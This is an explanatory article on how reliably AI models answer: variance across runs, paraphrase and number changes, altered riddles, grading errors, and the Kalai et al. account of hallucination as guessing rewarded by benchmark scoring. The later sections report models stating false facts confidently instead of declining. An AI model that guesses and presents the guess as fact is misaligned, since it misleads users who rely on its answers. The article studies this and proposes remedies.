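| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 9 | 98.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Voting can also lower accuracy, because it favors whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a model is right on 40% of runs and gives the same wrong answer on the other 60%, a vote over nine runs is right only about 27% of the time. If the model were right on 60% of runs, the same vote would raise its accuracy to about 73%.

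Hägele and colleagues tested a related method, averaging the probabilities from several runs instead of counting votes. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. Most of the reduction in variance comes from the first few runs. Averaging four runs cut variance to about a quarter, while averaging 32 removes about 97% of it but takes 32 times as much compute as a single run.

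On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models solved every prompt family at least once in four attempts, so their errors look more like Model A's than Model B's. A vote would probably correct many of them, especially on prompts where a model rarely fails. But one success in four attempts doesn't show that the right answer is the most common one. On a prompt that a model gets right only a quarter of the time, a vote could replace the occasional right answer with a wrong one. To show how many errors a vote would correct, testers would need to publish the number of correct runs for each prompt and how often each wrong answer occurred.

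### Why a chatbot's answer changes from day to day

Most people can't see a chatbot's settings and just ask again later. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested what happens when they do. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report that appears to cover the same test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

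The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other weaknesses were more common. Some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can repeat such mistakes every day, so a consistent answer may still be wrong.

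Random sampling can produce a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day, it has a 9% chance of being wrong on a given day and right on the next. Over ten weeks, this would happen about six times, even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

But the product may also have changed. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources and tests chatbots on false claims, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that AI companies regularly adjust their models and safeguards. Ten weeks is long enough for several such adjustments. Answers can also depend on the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations, according to NewsGuard.

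Web search is another possible cause. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* does not specify whether the chatbots could search the web. If they could, the model may have received different pages on different days, and a correct answer might reflect an article published that day. The answers would then not count as replies to a single-turn prompt. The benchmark's measure of consistency also includes questions "asked in different ways", so differences in wording are a separate source of variation.

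In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on false claims circulating online. It used the companies' developer APIs but did not specify a particular model for ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4. A general name like these can refer to different versions at different times, so if the answers later change, it is hard to tell why. Google objected that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date.

To separate these causes, a tester could ask each question 20 times on one day rather than once a day, with search off and the model version recorded, and repeat the set a week later. Differences within a day would come mostly from sampling. If the model answered a question correctly 18 times on the first day but only 8 times a week later, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the tester would have good reason to suspect that the product had changed.

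## How much does an answer depend on how the question is put?

Rewording a question usually moves a model's average score by only a few percentage points, but it can turn individual answers from right to wrong or vice versa. Changing the numbers in a problem sometimes has a much larger effect, at least in models from 2023 to early 2025. Even models from 2026 often fail when someone alters a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong.

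The egg question illustrates each change. Rewording it leaves the answer at four, and raising the number of eggs to 26 makes the answer five by the same method. But if Nadia needs 20 boxes, and the question is still how many boxes she must buy, the answer is 20, and a model that follows the usual pattern will wrongly divide by six.

### Paraphrases

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of wording alone in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from four public test sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone".

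Each paraphrase had to pass three automatic checks. It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1 mini had to classify both versions as asking for the same thing, and a separate language model had to classify each version as implying the other. Human annotators also judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test set.

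Thirteen models answered every version with deterministic decoding, which removes random sampling. The newest date from 2025, so they are several generations behind today's leading models. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But on up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts. Both maximums came from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, while GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, was more consistent.

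| Test set | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, average over all wordings | Verdict differs from the majority | Sets with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Averages stay steady because the changes cancel out. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 both with the original wording and by majority across wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 9.7% of questions, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On the two factual sets, a reply could also count as "not attempted", so some of the conflicts there are between a wrong answer and no answer.

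Faghih and colleagues define two further measures to show the range. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording, and strict accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every wording. They resemble pass@k and pass^k, with paraphrases in place of repeated runs. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, 20 in only some wordings and 10 in none, its best-case accuracy is 90% and its strict accuracy is 70%. In some cases, best-case accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording.

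Best-case and strict accuracy both depend on how many paraphrases the tester writes. An additional paraphrase can raise best-case accuracy and lower strict accuracy, but never the reverse. This makes it hard to compare studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

Faulty paraphrases also matter more than the high agreement figures suggest. On GSM8K, the annotators agreed with the software on 92.4% of pairs, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If the other 7.6% did change the meaning and were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases, which raised agreement to about 98%. The share of questions with a changed verdict then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%.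 So the instability of weak models is real, but bad paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the small effect measured in the stronger ones.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more accurate and more consistent across wordings, and so were models that reasoned before answering. Today's leading models are larger and reason at length, so they are probably less sensitive to wording than these figures imply, though the study doesn't test that.

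A user can reduce the problem by asking in several ways and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average when the wording changed, but only 0.4 when the most common answer across wordings was used. Having the model write its own paraphrases and then answer once takes less computation. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, this method raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but all six also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%.

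### New numbers in the same problem

Paraphrasing a problem doesn't change its answer, so a model could pass a paraphrase test by remembering the answer. Changing the numbers rules this out. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem, though the effect was small in some of the stronger models of the time. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) argue that models such as GPT-4o handled those problems well.

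Their own test uses a much simpler puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice, so if she has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model with several kinds of instruction.

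The 2023 GPT-4 model solved the puzzle on nearly every run with one pair of numbers and failed on nearly every run with another. Its average over the four versions of the puzzle was 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer. GPT-4's behavior was closer to mastery of some versions and systematic error on others than to the general uncertainty its average suggests. Voting among repeated runs would not have helped with the difficult versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

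To check whether the models could not follow family relationships or had misread the numbers, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed only the question.

| Question about Alice, with N brothers and M sisters | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does her brother have? | M + 1 | Accuracy swings with the numbers |
| How many brothers does her sister have? | N | High and mostly stable |
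| How many siblings does she have? | N + M | High and mostly stable |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | High and mostly stable |

The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original puzzle and requires the same addition. Models that could count Alice among the girls still left her out, or made some other mistake, when they had to count her brother's sisters. This result rules out trouble with reading or adding the numbers, but it doesn't explain why models solve the puzzle with one pair of numbers and fail with another.

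The puzzle became public in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly all versions of it, even when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy fell sharply on a closely related puzzle that names both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original puzzle had entered Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but stayed low on the one with both names. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that a leak occurred.

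Models that reason before answering did better, but most still scored differently when the numbers in the puzzle changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. One smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and were above 70% across several such puzzles, although leaks could have helped them too.

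These models date from early 2025 or before and were tested on a handful of number pairs in a few related puzzles. The best current model passes 92% of the prompt families in Humanity's First Exam, whose variants also change objects and wording. Swings as large as GPT-4's are therefore probably rare among the best current models on tasks this easy.

### Famous riddles with a changed detail

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one of the original riddles, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over and there is nothing to solve.

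Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times with extended reasoning off. Each time, they had to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also gave 100 people six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
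| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% | |
| People | 51% | 81% | |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 91% of the time they answered as if the trick were still there. People made the opposite mistake more often, taking a real riddle literally. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while many of the riddles were clearly in the models' training data.

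Some of the altered questions are also odd. "What do you call a fly with wings?" has the expected answer "a fly", but a person would probably look for a pun. Even the egg question ends with a request to explain how the leftover egg is possible, which suggests that something needs explaining. It is reasonable for a model to look for a trick, though in the egg question it should then find that the numbers add up.

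With reasoning off, the test shows only what these models answer immediately, without working through the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* found that longer reasoning helped most on text and symbolic tasks. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that tested 11 older models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, found something similar. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, and instructions to think in a structured way reduced the gap but did not close it.

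### The car-wash question

In February 2026, people on social media began sharing a question in which someone wants to get a car washed 50 meters from home and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although the usual advice for such a short trip is to walk. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, gave models the question with no other instructions and made them choose between walking and driving. Only five of the 53 chose to drive every time in repeated trials.

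This result is easy to overread, because a model can say "drive" without having thought about the car. It may simply favor driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Someone who has to move a couch needs a vehicle, for example, but someone who has to move a lamp can carry it. They kept 100 pairs on which human raters agreed, and ran each question seven times on ten models. Their main score, selectivity, is

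selectivity = P(demanding option | requirement applies) − P(demanding option | requirement removed)

The demanding option, such as taking the car, is the one that satisfies the hidden requirement. A model scores zero if it always chooses this option or if it never does.

| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
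| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly on a test that asked only the first half of each pair. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, since the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep.

Most kinds of hidden requirement no longer gave the ten models much trouble. They chose correctly in 92% to 100% of those cases, but in only 73% of cases where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of the latter cases. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

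*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,145 questions with impossible premises, such as how to carry water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55% of them and GPT-5.5 passed 46%. But the researchers selected questions that had already made a strong model fail, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They also counted an answer as a failure if the model noted the problem and then helped anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 22% of cases and helped without objecting in another 32%.

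Instructions placed around the car-wash question can change the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 under each of several conditions. The model never gave the correct answer, "drive", when it received the question alone. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, it answered correctly in 85% of runs. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), got 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same instruction. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in 0% of runs with one and 30% with the other.

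Both results could arise because the instruction makes "drive" more likely in general, rather than because it makes a model better at noticing hidden requirements. When Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When told to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option more often in cases where it wasn't needed.

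### Memory or misreading?

The usual explanation for failures on altered riddles is that the model matches the question to text that appeared often in its training data. If thousands of web pages in that data give the same riddle with the same solution, the riddle's opening words make that solution very likely, even in an altered version that keeps most of the wording. The alternative explanation is that the model misses the changed detail, as it might miss a small detail in any text.

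The two explanations predict different results when a tester keeps the logic of an altered riddle but tells it as a new story. If the model fails because it remembers the old solution, it should do better on the new story, because the wording no longer points to that solution. If it fails because it tends to overlook small details, the new story should be about as hard.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial, then rewrote 64 of the trivial versions with a different setting and different language. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten ones. OpenAI's o3 rose from 75% to 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66% and GPT-4o from 33% to 52%. Some wrong answers also looked like recitation. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, OpenAI's o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle, which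 was wrong for the trivial version.

Memory of the wording is therefore part of the cause, but the same figures suggest it's not the largest part, because rewriting removed only about 15% to 36% of each model's errors. The remaining errors could be misreadings, or the new stories may still have resembled the old puzzles closely enough to mislead the models.

Fascendini and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation of better recall, a model's odds of solving the original riddle rose by 43%, while its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. General carelessness should affect well-known and obscure riddles alike, so it would not produce this pattern.

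A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of the original riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude solved 35%. Gemini's higher score therefore doesn't come from having memorized fewer of the originals.

The best evidence on whether frequency in training affects accuracy would come from counting how often a text occurs in the training data. Companies don't publish the data behind their leading models, so researchers have to use open ones. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses OLMo, an open model with a searchable training corpus, and replaces common words in simple tasks with rarer ones. In a counting task, for example, the names of the fruits range from about a thousand to about ten million occurrences in the corpus. The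 task stays the same, so if accuracy falls as the names become rarer, frequency in training matters.

The car-wash failure needs another explanation, because there was no famous question with the answer "walk" for the models to recite. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly seven open models favored walking over driving. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would favor driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, except that it was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash.

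At short distances, this shift was too small to change the answer in six of the seven models, which switched to recommending driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always answered "drive", but it barely favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. So these models take the car into account but give it too little weight against the short distance. A model that had simply overlooked the car wash would treat both trips alike. The underweighting is a general habit, probably learned from many texts about short trips rather than remembered from a particular one.

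### Mistakes by the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring exaggerates the reported sensitivity of models to wording. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to each option, such as "A" or "B", rather than scoring a written answer. These probabilities can shift when the prompt labels the options with numbers instead of letters. Another method searches the reply for an exact phrase, so it marks a correct synonym as wrong.

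The researchers put questions from six test sets to seven models in 12 formats. They compared rigid scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the format, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between formats rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

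This is strong evidence that format has little effect on average scores, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each test set in all 12 formats, and their verdict was the same in every format for 73% of questions. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of minimal variation, but on the other 27% the model was right in some formats and wrong in others. For GPT-4.1 mini on the mathematics questions, the figure was 32%. The paraphrase study also found that individual answers changed while average scores stayed steady.

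That study scored answers more carefully than the work Hua and colleagues criticize. It treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA it accepted a verdict only if at least three of four judge models agreed. A small error rate in grading could still have inflated its count of conflicts. If the graders misgraded 1% of answers at random, a set of nine wordings would have about a 9% chance of containing at least one false verdict.

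Rigid scoring can't explain the results on the family puzzle, because models did well on control questions that used the same fixed format, with a number as the final answer. On the altered riddles, the gap appeared whether graders accepted only the expected answer or also allowed reasonable alternatives. The paired questions about hidden requirements had two labeled options, and at least 99.3% of replies clearly named one.

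A language model is not always a safer grader than a fixed rule. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions and told it about the hidden requirement, even for versions edited to remove that requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When given only the question, the right answer and the reply, the same model made no mistakes in 480 gradings.

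## Why do models state false facts instead of saying they do not know?

Models state false facts largely because their training rewards guessing. A model first learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and a made-up date resembles a real one. Later training corrects many of these errors, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. On one test of expert knowledge, leading models give a wrong answer instead of declining on 4% to 59% of the questions they don't get right, depending on the model.

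OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. It describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, all of them wrong. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the open model DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn.

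*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the birthday test to introduce a mathematical explanation of such errors. *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

### Why correct training text still produces errors

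In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Mistakes in that text are one source of false statements, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would make errors even if the text had no mistakes.

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. The sorter accepts a statement if its probability is above a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The proof shows that

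error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of false statements in what the model writes, the sorting error is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text. This gap is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model with a small gap is calibrated in this limited sense.

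The factor of two comes from how the pile is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. If it is above the cutoff, the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice its share of the pile. A true statement below the cutoff also leads to errors, because it has too little probability. In a calibrated model, the statements below the cutoff have about the same total probability as in the training text, so the probability missing from the true ones goes to false ones.

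Suppose a model's training text never gives Nadia's birthday. With no other information, the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are false, the cutoff is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The sorter therefore rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half the pile wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also the error rate of a random guess.

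A model could avoid stating a false fact by answering "I don't know", and its training text may contain many such replies. But a calibrated model produces them only about as often as the text does, whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. Removing every mistake from the text and adding admissions of ignorance would therefore not be enough to prevent false statements.

### Facts that appear only once

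Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of such facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The rule builds on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear nowhere else in it. If we set one mention aside at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 contain nothing about the person it concerns. The next mention from outside the collection therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. The rule uses facts that appear once to estimate how many facts are missing. It does not imply that a model forgets whatever it has read only once.

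The exact version has correction terms. With s for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a million birthday mentions, the term containing N is about 0.12, so a 20% share of single mentions implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million mentions, that minimum rises to about 18%. The rule of thumb is accurate only for very large collections. For those, the minimum can't be raised much further, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds s.

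The rule fits how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since the training text repeats it many times. But single mentions explain only some hallucinations. Models also invent references to books and articles, even though authors and publishers usually mention a title on many web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors occur when a model represents the facts poorly, much as tokens represent letters poorly.

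### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces hallucinations, but argue that the rest persist because of how tests are usually graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability q of being right, its expected score is q, while declining always scores zero, so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing. On 365 questions like the one about Nadia's birthday, a model that guesses would score about one point more than a model that declines, and would make about 364 false statements.

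On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. Ranking the two by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a fair answer with some false statements may earn 5 or 6 points, while "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so a change that reduces guessing can appear to make the model worse.

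Human raters may add to the problem. In a common form of later training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the main model learns to sound certain. If so, changing the tests would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

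### A scoring rule with a confidence target

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and some Indian entrance exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − L(1 − q)

This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence target t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

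L = t/(1 − t)

At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) Giving "I don't know" a score equal to the target, and a wrong answer zero, creates the same incentive.

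Penalties like this are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose stating them in the question so that the model can adjust to the stakes. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the number of people an elevator can carry may be dangerous. If the question doesn't state a confidence threshold, the test has to impose one, and a model suited to one use will seem to answer too rarely or too readily for another.

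To see how this would change a developer's choices, the researchers tested a simple remedy on four models using SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it declined to answer. The table shows results without and with this check. The middle column is calculated from the published scores.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
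|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 14 → 17 |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With the penalty for wrong answers stated in the question, the check improved every score. Kalai and colleagues also report gains of 1 or 2 points with a stated penalty of zero, but those gains came from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined.

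Even without the check, stating the penalty led the models to decline more often as the target rose, with one exception. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. A user who asks a model to answer only when it is 90% sure can expect fewer guesses, but many of the remaining answers will not meet that standard.

### Objections to the theory

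Some researchers consider hallucination unavoidable. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no model of limited size can correctly approximate every computable function, so some inputs will always produce errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained. A system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it responded to everything else with "I don't know".

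This reply shows that hallucination is not logically inevitable, but such a system would be of little use. It leaves open the harder question of how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

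The proof about pretraining also doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will hallucinate, because its result depends on the model's calibration, which later training can worsen. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after further training. A model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated in the proof's sense, since it would decline to answer far more often than people do in its training text.

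The argument about grading is more convincing as a description of incentives than as an explanation of what current models do. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing and that accuracy scores would discourage one remedy. The most direct test of whether grading causes hallucinations would be to train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare the results, but they did not do this.

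Another difficulty is that people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated confidence target are closer to real use. They compare the model to a student who guesses in exams, where the rules reward it, but not in everyday conversation. It remains to be tested whether a model trained on stated targets would also avoid guessing when the prompt contains none.

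Dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, because it has no place for "sometime in autumn", a useful and truthful answer about Kalai's birthday. The researchers call this division a false trichotomy but defend it as an improvement on grading with only two outcomes. They also note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

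### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark to measure both what models know and how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Software wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct.

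The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A separate model then grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). From these counts, Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

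The index is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% when Google released it in November 2025. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of that 46% were false answers, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong, not 88%. Subtracting that share from the accuracy gives an index of about 13 or 14, in line with the 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

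The table compares it with four other models from 2025 on the original test. The shares of wrong answers, the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus and the two negative indexes are calculated.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
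| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best index despite having the highest hallucination rate, because it gave far more right answers than the others. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest false statements but gave few right answers. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, Haiku would score about −50 and Gemini about −67, and both would do worse than a model that always declined to answer.

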